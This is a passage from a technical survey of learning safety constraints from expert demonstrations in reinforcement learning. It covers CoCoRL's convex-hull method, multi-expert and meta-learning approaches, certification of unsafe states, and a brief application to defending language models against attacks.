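Each inequality limits a weighted total of the features, as a constraint in a CMDP does. By Theorem 2, the learner can always take a new reward, add the inequalities for the hull, and solve the problem with an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. It doesn't need to know the number of true constraints, which may differ from the number of inequalities.

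The program finds the inequalities with a standard algorithm called Quickhull. It adds the demonstrations one at a time, always taking the one farthest from the current hull, and stops when the rest are close enough. Leaving out the rest can only make the hull smaller, so it doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

The feature expectations are a bigger problem, because the program has to estimate them from recordings. Theorem 5 gives a number of recordings per expert that keeps any excess over the limits small with high probability. With 200 experts, four features, four constraints and $\gamma=0.9$, the formula requires about 19,000 recordings of each expert to keep the excess within 0.1, in totals that can reach 10, with 95% confidence. The proof seems to leave out a square in the inequality it uses, and correcting this raises the number to about 48,000.

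For exact safety, Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a region of uncertainty around each estimate and certifying only points that lie in every hull consistent with these regions. With few recordings per expert, there may be no such points. Lindner and colleagues note that the learner then needs another assumption, such as that every recorded trajectory is safe, not just the expert's average.

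### How many experts are enough

A safe set can be too small to be useful, so Lindner and colleagues also ask when the hull contains a policy as good as the best safe one. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the experts are exactly optimal, that all rewards are weighted sums of the same features as the costs, and that new rewards come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. If the true safe set has at most $N$ corners, the chance of falling short of the best safe policy is at most $p$ after

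$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(p/N)}{\log(1-p/N)}$$

demonstrations. For 10 corners and $p=0.1$, this gives 459.

The proof uses the fact that a linear reward is highest at some corner of the safe set, so each optimal expert demonstrates a corner (apart from some degenerate cases). The learner does worse than optimal only if the new reward requires a corner that no expert has shown. If a corner is best for a share $q$ of rewards, the chance that a new task needs it but none of $k$ experts has shown it is $q(1-q)^k$. This chance is small when $q$ is large, because some expert has probably shown the corner, and also when $q$ is small, because new tasks seldom need it.

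The formula is quite loose. For ten corners, the sum of the largest possible values of $q(1-q)^k$ is below 0.1 with 37 demonstrations, and if all ten corners are equally likely, 22 are enough. But the number of corners grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty linear limits on ten features can produce a safe set with 4,004 corners, for which the theorem requires about 424,000 demonstrations and the tighter sum requires about 14,700.

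In tests with a single state, Lindner and colleagues also found that CoCoRL needed more demonstrations when there were more features, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

Theorem 4 replaces perfect experts with ones who choose better policies more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta G}$, where $G$ is the policy's expected total reward. The resulting number of demonstrations is too large to be useful in practice. With two features, 10 corners, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.1$, it is about 2.2 billion. The proof also treats a probability density as a probability. If the possible policies form a continuum, such an expert will almost never choose a policy exactly at a corner, so the shortfall can shrink towards zero but won't disappear after finitely many demonstrations.

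If the experts are optimal and have linear rewards, the learner can also prove some policies unsafe. With only the first two drivers, for example, a policy at (0.7, 0.05) lies on the line from the first driver through the second, a little beyond the second. The second driver could have driven like the first but didn't, so his reward can't fall from the first driver's policy to his own. If it rises, he would have liked (0.7, 0.05) even better, so that policy must have been unsafe. This is the cheaper-route argument again, but the learner doesn't need to know the reward. It does need to assume that each expert's reward distinguishes between at least two of the demonstrated policies. Otherwise an expert who was indifferent to everything would appear to have rejected the alternatives.

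### What the results against inverse reinforcement learning show

Lindner and colleagues use the two coin-toss examples from the first section to prove Propositions 1 and 2, their argument against using IRL. Proposition 1 is that every reward IRL could infer may have an unsafe optimal policy. Its proof relies on a CMDP in which every safe policy is random. The proof doesn't show that IRL is unsafe in general, because a robot that must never enter a certain cell, for example, can be safe without acting randomly.

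According to Proposition 2, two tasks may have no shared penalty. The separate weights of Kim and colleagues solve this for the two tasks in the proof, but they fail if a third task gives the first action 1 more reward than the second. The coin toss is optimal in that task only if the penalty is higher for the first action, whereas the second task needs a higher penalty for the second action. Positive weights can't change which action has the higher penalty. The example has two true constraints, one on each action, and a learner would need two constraint functions with separate weights to represent them. Kim and colleagues assume a single true constraint, so their reply holds in their setting but doesn't fully remove the difficulty.

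### Tests on grids and at a junction

The first experiments use 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells where the agent's visits are limited. Four constraints with random limits apply to these cells. The experts share the constraints but have different rewards. Lindner and colleagues averaged the results over 100 random repetitions.

They compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL. The first infers a separate reward for each expert and adds their average to the new task's reward. The second splits each expert's reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third is given the true rewards and learns only the penalty. A fourth baseline, an idealised form of imitation, stores the experts' exact policies and picks the best one for the new task.

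The driving experiments use a simulated four-way junction. The agent may exceed the speed limit in at most 20% of steps, get too close to another car in 20%, leave the road in 10% and collide in 5%. (A "safe" policy in this experiment can therefore still have accidents.) The demonstrations come from simulated drivers with different destinations and different preferences about speed and heading. There were five repetitions, and in both domains the researchers also changed the task or the environment after training:

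| Setting | Change after training | CoCoRL | IRL | Idealised imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | none | safe | unsafe | same as CoCoRL |
| Grid | new goals | safe | unsafe | same as CoCoRL |
| Grid | no more random moves | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Junction | none | safe | often unsafe | safe, more reward |
| Junction | drive straight on, after demonstrations of turns only | safe | unsafe more often | safe, much less reward |
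| Junction | other drivers aggressive instead of defensive | safe | often unsafe | unsafe |

In the third grid test, the agent's moves were random 20% of the time during training and never afterwards. An expert's stored policy can visit the limited cells more often once the environment changes. CoCoRL instead looks for a policy whose feature totals in the new environment fall inside the hull of the original demonstrations. That policy is safe under any dynamics if the features and limits stay the same.

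The IRL agents at the junction mostly avoided crashes, which the reward also penalised, but they broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. On a new task, the learned penalty was probably the wrong size. IRL did slightly better on the grids, according to results in an appendix. Without transfer, two of the three versions became safe as the number of demonstrations grew, though they earned less than they safely could have. The version that knew the rewards earned a lot but remained unsafe.

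CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards at the junction. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The agent then used a default controller that waits in front of the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Some of CoCoRL's safety record is therefore due to the default controller, although every policy the search found inside the hull was also safe.

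### Can the learner do anything new?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL "elegant" but object that it forces the learner to replay what the experts did, so it can't meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly, but they point out that their agent learned to drive straight ahead from recordings that contained only left and right turns, which the imitation baseline couldn't do.

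Which side is right depends on the features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the constraints, the best point in the hull is always a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. CoCoRL can then do no better than the best demonstration it was given, unless the dynamics change. This happened on the grids, where its results were identical to the imitation baseline's, even with new goals.

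At the junction, the simulator describes driving with nine features, including whether the car reached its destination by turning left, turning right or going straight. The researchers built the hull from only the four that record speeding, tailgating, collisions and leaving the road. The hull therefore doesn't restrict the car's route, and the agent can take a new one if it doesn't break the rules more than a mixture of the experts would.

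The researchers chose the four features "for simplicity" and write that the method also works with all nine if there are more, and more diverse, demonstrations. For this test, the extra demonstrations would have to include driving straight on. Every driver who turned has a total of zero for going straight, so every mixture of them does too, and a hull in nine dimensions would exclude the new route however many turns were demonstrated. The agent could generalise because the researchers had already selected the features that matter for safety. Kim and colleagues gave their program similar help when they made the Ant's constraint depend on speed alone or position alone.

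The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about the method, but the drawback is real. CoCoRL can produce new behaviour from old recordings when the user knows which few features matter. Otherwise, the user must include every feature that might matter, and the hull may then contain little besides the demonstrations themselves. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using the rewards and a set of candidate constraints, which CoCoRL doesn't require.

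### A polytope for language models

Chen, As and Krause (2025), two of whom worked on CoCoRL, adapted the idea to language models in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They treat a text as a trajectory and each next word (or part of a word) as an action. They look for a polytope, a region with flat sides, in the space of the model's internal activations. Quickhull is far too slow because even the smallest of their three models represents a text by 1,536 numbers, so they train a classifier whose boundary consists of flat pieces. If the activations leave the region while the model is writing, the program moves them back inside.

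Unlike CoCoRL, this method needs unsafe examples. Each training text is labelled safe or unsafe, either by human annotators or according to whether an attack on the model succeeded. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama2-7B and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no change in their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. For Ministral-8B, it fell from 55.77% to 3.25%, but the method could make the model's answers incoherent under attack.

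CoCoRL's proof doesn't carry over to this method. The proof covers mixtures of policies known to be safe, while the classifier draws a boundary between labelled examples and may put it in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more rigorous theory is still missing. Their best defence used 20 to 30 flat pieces, but fewer may be enough when each classifier handles a single category of harm. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of 14 categories and found that two pieces worked best for 12 of them, though they didn't test this against attacks.

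## What each approach assumes about the demonstrations

All four approaches start from recordings of safe behaviour, but they differ in what else they assume about those recordings and the tasks demonstrated.

| Assumption | One trajectory or task | Chou and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations are safe | yes | yes | yes | yes, on average for each expert |
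| They are optimal, or nearly so | in some methods | yes, locally or within a known margin | no | only to guarantee high reward |
| The cost or reward is known | in some methods | yes, apart from some weights | yes | no |
| The dynamics are known | in some methods | yes, or a simulator | a simulator | only to find new behaviour |
| The tasks are diverse | no | helpful | yes, for use on new tasks | helpful |
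| The same constraint governs all tasks | no | yes | yes | yes |

The methods in the first column vary the most in what they assume. Li and Berenson's method needs only one recorded demonstration and a model of the scene. Scobee and Sastry's method needs the reward and the dynamics, and it assumes that the expert tends to prefer higher rewards.

### When the expert isn't optimal

On the three-by-three grid, a margin of $\delta=0.5$ for the expert's cost was too large to prove the centre unsafe. The straight route still counts as evidence as long as

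$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{1+\delta}>2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta<\sqrt2-1\approx0.41.$$

So the learner can prove the centre unsafe if the expert may be up to 41% worse than ideal, but can prove nothing about it if the expert may be worse than that. Most detours leave much less room for error. If a detour is only 5% longer than the alternative, the learner can prove nothing from it once $\delta$ reaches 0.05.

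The researcher has to choose $\delta$, because it can't be inferred from the recordings. Suppose the centre is safe and the expert walked along the top because there is a window there. A researcher who sets $\delta=0.1$, because people rarely walk more than 10% further than they must, will conclude that the centre is unsafe. The recording along the bottom row is consistent with that conclusion.

The other approaches also keep the robot out of the centre, but for different reasons. In Kim and colleagues' game, the agent learns the expert's habit of avoiding the centre, which doesn't violate their guarantee. If the features include visits to each cell, Lindner and colleagues' method rejects routes through the centre because no expert took one, but it doesn't label the centre itself unsafe.

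In all of these cases the robot wastes some effort but does no harm. A false constraint becomes dangerous when the learner also assumes something about the shape of the unsafe set. Suppose only the top-left corner cell is unsafe, and the learner correctly assumes that the unsafe set is a single rectangle. It wrongly infers from the detour that the centre is unsafe. No rectangle can cover both cells without covering part of the expert's path, so the learner certifies the unsafe corner as safe.

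In a test by Zhang and colleagues, imperfect demonstrations may have caused an error of this kind. Simulated robots had to stay in front of a line at position −3, and the program was given everything about the constraint except the line's position. It estimated that position as −2.98 from one HalfCheetah demonstration and −2.05 from one BlockedAnt demonstration. The second estimate wrongly forbids almost a third of the permitted space between the line and position zero. The researchers note that BlockedAnt's demonstrations also satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

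### When the reward isn't known

A learner can't tell whether an expert is careless about path length or is maximising something else, such as time near the window. One could try to estimate the expert's reward first, as Scobee and Sastry did from walks across a floor, and it matters that the floor was empty.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how far an expert's behaviour determines the reward. Without constraints, and with a bonus for random behaviour, the behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in some function of the state and leaves the best policy the same. With safety constraints, the behaviour may determine even less. If an expert is forbidden to enter an area, their behaviour gives no information about whether they would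 enjoy being there. But to use a reward under new dynamics or new constraints, one has to know it up to a constant.

Demonstrations recorded under the constraint may therefore be a poor basis for estimating the reward. Unconstrained demonstrations are often unavailable because, for example, nobody will demonstrate how they would drive if collisions didn't matter.

### Experts who want different things

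A second expert can correct the mistake about the window by not caring about the view. If that person walks straight through the centre, the learner has evidence that the cell is safe. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such differences between types of expert, although nobody has labelled which recording belongs to which type. If $C$ is the set of shared hard constraints, a trajectory that avoids $C$ has probability

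$$P(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of experts of type $k$, and $R_k$ and $Z_k(C)$ are that type's versions of $R$ and $Z$ in the maximum-entropy model. The program repeats three steps:

1. It estimates which type produced each recording. If a recording has probability 0.3 under one type and 0.1 under the other, and both types are equally common, it assigns the recording 75% to the first and 25% to the second.
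2. It updates the share and the reward weights of each type, counting each recording in proportion to these percentages.
3. It adds constraints one at a time, much like Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, choosing among the cells that no expert visited.

The researchers tested this on small grids with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and water. One type of expert liked grass and the other liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. From ten demonstrations of each type, the program found the water cells and learned what each type liked. It also wrongly marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that no expert had visited. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because both types also had a negative weight for water, so the program would have predicted much the same behaviour whether it treated water as forbidden or merely unpleasant.

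On a 5×5 grid, the mean squared error of the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. If each cell is either safe or unsafe, 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25. Grouping the experts probably explains little of this advantage. In an ablation with 50 repetitions, the error was 0.027 when the program assumed one type of expert and 0.023 when it assumed two, and the results varied by more than 0.03 between repetitions. It may matter more that both versions estimate the reward from the demonstrations, while the baselines take it as given.

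The user also has to supply the number of types. If the threshold is too low, the program forbids cells that the experts merely disliked, as happens with Scobee and Sastry's threshold. Different tastes help only if some expert uses the cell. If everyone in the building likes the window, for example, the centre will still look forbidden.

### When the constraint isn't shared

If the expert walks straight from top-middle through the centre to bottom-middle in a third task, no shared constraint fits all the recordings. In Chou and colleagues' integer program, the detour implies $\mathcal O_5=1$, while the new recording requires $\mathcal O_2+\mathcal O_5+\mathcal O_8=0$. The program has no solution, so the user learns that something is wrong.

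When one expert's detour around the centre conflicts with another's path across it, the constraint may differ between the tasks. For example, only the first expert may have been carrying a full glass. But the first may instead have wanted to look out of the window, the second may have broken the rule, or the cost function may be wrong. The program can't distinguish between these explanations, although the user can at least see that the conflict disappears if either recording is left out.

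The other approaches to pooling produce no such warning. Kim and colleagues' program first discards every candidate constraint that any expert violates. After the new recording, every remaining candidate gives the centre a cost of zero, so the agent for the first task walks across it with the full glass. The only sign of a problem is that this agent's path is 0.83 shorter than the expert's, and people may not recognise it as one because the theory allows agents to outperform experts.

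Lindner and colleagues' method can always compute a convex hull, whether or not the experts obeyed the same rule. If the only feature is the number of visits to the centre, the hull now includes a visit, with or without a glass. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* would not detect the problem either, because it can forbid only cells that no expert has visited.

The assumption that the expert acts optimally is often false, but it makes it easier to detect when tasks don't share the same constraints. It lets us predict what the expert would have done, and later recordings can contradict those predictions. Methods that assume less about the expert provide fewer such checks.

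False sharing can also go unnoticed in Chou and colleagues' program. Suppose the full glass is the real reason for avoiding the centre, but nobody records the trip through it. The other two recordings are consistent with each other. When the robot has to get from top-middle to bottom-middle with empty hands, it goes through the middle-left cell, a path of length 2.83 instead of 2. It will do this every time, because it never enters the centre and so can't find out that it's allowed to when its hands are empty.

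The learner could solve this problem with a constraint space that includes whether the robot is carrying a glass. It could then forbid the robot from being in the centre with a glass, a constraint that holds in every task. But the nine cells would become eighteen combinations, and the learner could no longer infer anything about the robot with a glass from a recording without one. To combine the recordings again, it would need a further assumption, such as that a glass can add restrictions but never remove any. Every cell that an expert crosses with a glass would then also be safe without one.

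### Constraints that are related but not identical

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let each task have its own reward, cost function and limit. They assume only that the tasks are similar enough for a good starting point on one to help with another. Their method learns this starting point from many training tasks, then adapts it to a new task using a few demonstrations.

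Let $\theta$ and $\omega$ be the common starting points for the reward and the cost, and let $\varphi_i$ and $\eta_i$ be the versions adapted to task $i$. The program solves

$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L_i(\varphi_i,\eta_i),\qquad \eta_i=\arg\min_\eta\Big[G_i(\eta;\varphi_i)+\frac\lambda2\|\eta-\omega\|^2\Big].$$

Here $L_i$ measures how badly the adapted reward and cost predict the expert's actions. The adapted reward $\varphi_i$ is one gradient step from $\theta$. The function $G_i$ is low when the cost penalises a newly trained agent heavily and the expert lightly. The last term penalises the distance between the task's own constraint and the common one.

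The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the tasks share. Each task gets its own constraint when $\lambda$ is zero, but all tasks must use the same one if it is very large. For an intermediate case, suppose the constraint is a minimum distance from obstacles, the shared value is 0.6 metres, and the only demonstration of a new task suggests 1 metre. If $G_i$ were simply $\frac12(\eta-1)^2$, then $\lambda=1$ would give 0.8 metres and $\lambda=9$ would give 0.64. Liu and Zhu's convergence proof requires $\lambda$ to be above a certain constant, so it doesn't cover small values of $\lambda$, where the tasks share very little.

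They also bound the error on a new task. The bound grows with the distance between the new task and the training tasks, which they measure by how differently the experts behave:

$$d(\mu_i,\mu_j)=\int\!\!\int|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)|\,da\,ds,$$

where $\mu_i(s,a)$ is how often the expert in task $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. They prefer this to comparing rewards or costs because different functions can describe the same task. But it also means that the distance says little about whether two tasks have the same constraint. On the grid, the experts on the top and bottom routes have no cell in common, so their distance is 2, the maximum, even if the same cells are unsafe for both. Someone who makes the detour because of a full glass and someone who makes it because of the window have a distance of zero.

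Liu and Zhu tested the method on a real drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The goal and the obstacles moved from task to task. There were 50 training tasks and 10 test tasks, with one demonstration for each test task:

| What the drone learned from | Reached the goal safely | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Common starting point, adapted to the new task | 96% | 2% |
| Reward and constraint fitted to all training recordings together | 71% | 11% |
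| The new demonstration alone | 62% | 16% |
| Common starting point for the reward only, no constraint | 45% | 33% |

The top two methods ranked in the same order on three simulated robots. Violation rates were 0 to 4% with the adapted starting point and 16 to 22% with simple pooling.

Simple pooling beat learning from a single demonstration, even though the obstacles were in different places each time. This shows that a learner can benefit from related tasks without assuming that their constraints are identical. The drawback is that every new task needs at least one demonstration, whereas with a truly shared constraint, a robot can do a new task that nobody has shown it. The result doesn't count against the methods of Chou and colleagues or Kim and colleagues, which assume that the constraint stays the same and were not part of the comparison.

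Experts may also agree on what is dangerous but not on how careful to be. If one driver keeps at least 20 metres from the car in front and another keeps at least 40, a learner that discards every constraint any expert violates can't require more than the less cautious driver's 20 metres. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) instead learns a distribution from demonstrations of many tasks and adjusts the level of caution for each new task. It assumes that all demonstrations were safe in their original environments, but that they reflect each expert's attitude to risk and may not suit a changed environment.

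Their neural network looks at a trajectory and estimates the probability $x$ that it is safe. Because the network may be unsure, it gives a whole distribution for $x$, with values between 0 and 1. The program then computes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the lowest values:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\mathbb E\big[x\mid x\le x_q\big],$$

where $x_q$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the distribution lies. With $q=1$ this is the ordinary average. A smaller $q$ gives more weight to the possibility that the trajectory is unsafe.

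For example, suppose two trajectories each have a mean predicted probability of 0.67 of being safe. The network was trained on few trajectories like the first, so it predicts the wide distribution Beta(2, 1). It was trained on many like the second, so its prediction there is the much narrower Beta(20, 10). At $q=0.25$, the first trajectory scores 0.33 and the second about 0.56. A rule that requires a score of at least 0.5 accepts both trajectories at $q=1$ but only the second at $q=0.25$.

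During training, the program picks $q$ at random, so the network learns to work at every level of caution. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting many states that satisfy the constraint, which should help it adapt to new tasks. For a new task, Yoo and Seo try several values of $q$ and keep the best. They report better safety and more successful runs than with the baselines.

This separates the part of the constraint that tasks share from the part that depends on the task, but someone still has to judge which value of $q$ is best. If that involves counting violations in the new environment, they must already know what counts as a violation there, and the agent may have to commit some during the search.

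### Choosing which tasks to demonstrate

Having many tasks doesn't guarantee that they are informative. After the expert's detour on the grid, 32 unsafe sets remain possible. Recording the same task again leaves 16 at best, if the expert takes the lower detour and so shows that the bottom-middle cell is safe. A task along the bottom row leaves only 4, whatever the expert does. Its start and goal must be safe, and the bottom-middle cell is safe if the expert walks straight through it and unsafe if the expert takes a longer way round.

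Qiu and colleagues choose tasks on this principle in continuous spaces. Their program can't predict exactly where a demonstration will touch the boundary, because that depends on the constraint being learned. So it takes several plausible constraints and searches for a start and goal that should make the expert touch an uncertain point on the boundary of each.

How to do this depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the obstacle bulges outwards, the program shifts the chosen point slightly into it and searches for a start and a goal on either side, on a line (or, in more dimensions, a hyperplane) that runs along the boundary. An efficient path between them has to bend round the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, such a path might cross the hollow without touching the boundary, so the program searches at right angles to the boundary instead. Because the obstacle's shape isn't known in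 advance, the learner tries both searches.

Even when the program chooses tasks well, the expert must still give locally optimal demonstrations, and the program must have the correct dynamics and cost function, which here measures the smoothness of the path. An expert who leaves extra room at the chosen point will make the obstacle look bigger than it is.

The program may also propose an unsafe start, since it can only check its proposals against its own guesses. The demonstrator would have to refuse, and the refusal would itself be useful evidence. On the grid, a refusal is the only way to find out that a top corner is unsafe.

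### Doing without unsafe data

An agent that trains by trial and error produces its own examples of unsafe behaviour by breaking the constraint as it learns. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. An earlier method, ICSDICE, avoids trial and error by learning from fixed recordings, but these include behaviour that may have broken the constraint, which someone had to produce. Zhang and colleagues need only safe demonstrations, because their program generates unsafe examples with a learned model of the dynamics.

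A lemma justifies this by adapting the cheaper-route argument to short pieces of a trajectory. Suppose the agent starts from a state the expert passed through and replaces the expert's next $H$ actions with others. Its total is the reward over these steps plus the highest reward it could still safely earn afterwards. If this total exceeds the expert's, at least one of the $H$ steps must have broken the constraint. Otherwise, the new actions followed by the best safe continuation would be a safe trajectory better than the expert's.

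The reward after the $H$ steps matters because some changes raise the reward at first but lower it later. A driver who brakes before a bend earns less over the next second than one who speeds up. Without the later reward, the learner would infer that going fast on the straight was forbidden, when the actual problem is leaving the road in the bend.

Instead of unsafe data, the lemma requires a known reward, the true dynamics, the true value of the best safe continuation and a globally optimal expert. Requiring global optimality excludes someone who walks round a pillar on the longer side, even though the rest of the method is designed for locally optimal demonstrations. In practice, the program estimates the dynamics and the later reward from the recordings, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect the conditions to hold exactly.

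The training also goes further than the lemma, which shows only that at least one step of a better trajectory is unsafe. It raises the average value of the learned constraint over all the trajectory's steps, so it can mark harmless steps as unsafe. Chou and colleagues' integer program avoids this by requiring only that at least one cell be unsafe. To justify the averaging, the researchers report a check in which many of the states on these trajectories were unsafe.

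Despite these approximations, the learned and true unsafe regions overlapped by 71% on average in four simulated mazes (the area they share divided by the area that either covers), compared with 43% for ICSDICE. Each method marked the 15% of positions it rated most dangerous, so the overlap measures how well a method locates the obstacles more than how well it estimates their size. On five simulated robots, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with ICSDICE, although the agent also earned less reward on three of them.

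For the robots, the new method learned the constraint from 50,000 expert transitions (single steps from one state to the next), while ICSDICE also had 200,000 from suboptimal behaviour. The researchers then trained the final agents on recorded transitions, after removing those that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. This suggests that the agents were still trained on both expert and suboptimal transitions, even though the new method had learned the constraint from the expert ones alone.

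## What can be certified as safe or unsafe

The network that Zhang and colleagues train gives every position a danger score, even where the recordings contain no evidence. A planner that relies on such scores can't distinguish a well-supported judgement from a guess. Certification separates the two. A state is certified unsafe if every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids it, and certified safe if every such constraint allows it. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of consistent constraints, and let $\mathcal A(\theta)$ and $\mathcal S(\theta)$ be the unsafe and safe sets under constraint $\theta$. Then

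$$\mathcal G_{\text{unsafe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal F}\mathcal A(\theta),\qquad \mathcal G_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal F}\mathcal S(\theta),$$

and everything outside these two sets is uncertain.

### Testing one cell at a time

Listing all the consistent constraints is feasible only on tiny grids, since 100 cells allow about $10^{30}$ unsafe sets. Chou and colleagues therefore test each cell separately. They assume that the cell is safe and check whether any unsafe set still fits the data. If none does, the cell must be unsafe. They certify a cell as safe in the same way, by assuming that it is unsafe and finding that no set fits. If some set fits under each assumption, the answer is "unsure".

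On the three-by-three grid, the expert's detour is enough to certify the centre cell as unsafe. The bottom-middle cell stays uncertain because it is unsafe in 16 of the 32 remaining sets and safe in the rest.

If the learner assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe set, it can certify a cell as safe only when an expert has visited it, and as unsafe exactly when the cell is the only unvisited one on some lower-cost route. Every lower-cost route must contain at least one unsafe cell, so marking more unvisited cells as unsafe never conflicts with the data. Any unvisited cell could therefore be unsafe. It could also be safe, with every other unvisited cell marked unsafe, unless some lower-cost route crosses it and no other unvisited cell.

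A lemma in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* shows that a learner can only lose certificates by considering more candidate constraints, because each certificate must hold under all of them. Considering fewer candidates can add certificates, but these may be false if the true constraint has been excluded.

### Three sets left out of 33.5 million

In the 5×5 experiment, a robot can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and takes the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped obstacle. The grid is small enough for the program to list every cheaper route. Chou and colleagues counted the unsafe sets that remained possible after each demonstration:

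| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Safe cells and inferred unsafe trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The first row depends only on how many cells the experts visited. The first demonstration crossed seven of the 25 cells, leaving 18 unvisited cells and $2^{18}=262{,}144$ sets. After four demonstrations, eight cells were unvisited and $2^8=256$ sets remained. The inferred trajectories reduced these to three.

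Extra unsafe cells never conflict with the data, so three sets can remain only if they all mark the same six cells as unsafe and differ on the other two. One set marks the first of these two cells as unsafe, one marks the second, and one marks both. No further task can show which set is correct, because every shortcut that crosses one of the two cells also crosses the other.

The counts also show that the third and fourth demonstrations revealed nothing new about the obstacle. Each visited two new safe cells, which divided the counts in both rows by four. The program could already certify all six unsafe cells after the second demonstration.

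### Only the outer shell

Safe demonstrations can't certify the whole interior of a larger obstacle as unsafe. According to Theorem 1 of Chou and colleagues, if the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, every state that the program can certify as unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the obstacle's boundary.

The proof starts from a lower-cost trajectory $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that must contain at least one unsafe state. The learner can certify that $x_i$ is the unsafe state only if all the other states are known to be safe, including the previous one, $x_{i-1}$. The robot moves from $x_{i-1}$ to $x_i$ in one step, so the two states are at most $\Delta x$ apart. Since $x_{i-1}$ is outside the obstacle and $x_i$ is inside it, the line between them crosses the obstacle's boundary, so $x_i$ is at most $\Delta x$ from that boundary.

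For a round pillar with a radius of one metre, the shell contains 19% of the pillar's area when steps are 10 cm and 2% when they are 1 cm. In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary itself. A route through the middle of the pillar is certainly unsafe, but the learner can't identify which of its many unsafe points made it so.

The learner may not be able to certify even the whole shell. If the cost is path length, a path that dips into a long straight wall and comes back out is longer than one that follows the wall, so it isn't a shortcut the learner can use. The dynamics can also leave no alternative to the expert's movements, and then there are no cheaper trajectories to learn from. In their experiments, Chou and colleagues could certify much less than the true obstacles. They attribute this to the cost function and the limited number of demonstrations.

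There is no similar limit for safe states. An expert can start a task in any safe state, so enough demonstrations could in principle certify the whole safe set.

### When a certificate is correct

Certificates are correct as long as the true constraint is one of the candidates and fits all the information given to the learner. The program certifies a state as unsafe only if every candidate that fits this information forbids the state, so the true constraint must forbid it too.

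Correct certification requires every demonstration to be safe and every inferred trajectory to be truly unsafe. The learner therefore needs the right cost function and dynamics, and an expert who is optimal or within the known margin $\delta$. On a grid, each cell must also be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The 2019 experiment with the diagonal I shape violated this condition, and the grid method certified some safe space as unsafe. For robots that move in discrete steps, Chou and colleagues also required obstacles to be at least one step thick, although their 2019 proof does not use this condition.

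Continuous movement causes another problem, because the program checks a trajectory only at certain moments. A shortcut may enter the obstacle between two of them. If all but one of the recorded points lie in cells known to be safe, the program will certify the remaining point's cell as unsafe, even if that cell is free. By Theorem 2, this cannot happen if the program checks at least one point in every cell the trajectory crosses. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that any cell wrongly certified as unsafe is no further from the obstacle than the robot can travel during the sampled stretch.

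In the Dubins' car experiment, the car moves one unit per second and the longest trajectory lasted 14.1 seconds, so the theorem would still hold if the program had marked free cells 14 units away as unsafe. Chou and colleagues found much smaller errors in practice. They also discard an inferred trajectory if a later demonstration visits the cell thought to make it unsafe, but this can't correct errors in cells that no demonstration visits.

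Checking more points would be safer, but it would also produce fewer certificates, since each trajectory would then cross more unvisited cells.

### What a known shape adds

A learner that knows the shape of the unsafe set can certify its interior as unsafe. If the set is a single box and the points $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$ are certified unsafe, the whole rectangle between them is unsafe too, because any box that contains both points also contains that rectangle. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, certifying the rim of the pillar certifies all of it. In general, demonstrations can certify at most what follows from the shell and the shape together.

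The constraint space is now continuous, so the program can't test every point. It starts from a chosen point and searches for the nearest one that some constraint consistent with the demonstrations classifies differently. Every closer point has the same certificate as the starting point. For a box, searching along each dimension finds the limits faster.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* proves that the certificates are correct if the learner uses at least the true number of boxes. With too few boxes, both kinds of certificate can be false, although every box the program infers still overlaps the true unsafe set. On the U-shaped obstacle, using three boxes instead of two removed the false certificates, but the remaining ones covered less of the obstacle. The grid method made no mistakes on this obstacle but certified little of it.

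The researchers also argue that the number of boxes approaches the true number as demonstrations cover the space. This may not hold when no demonstration can reveal part of the constraint, such as an unsafe top corner on the small grid.

### What locally optimal demonstrations can certify

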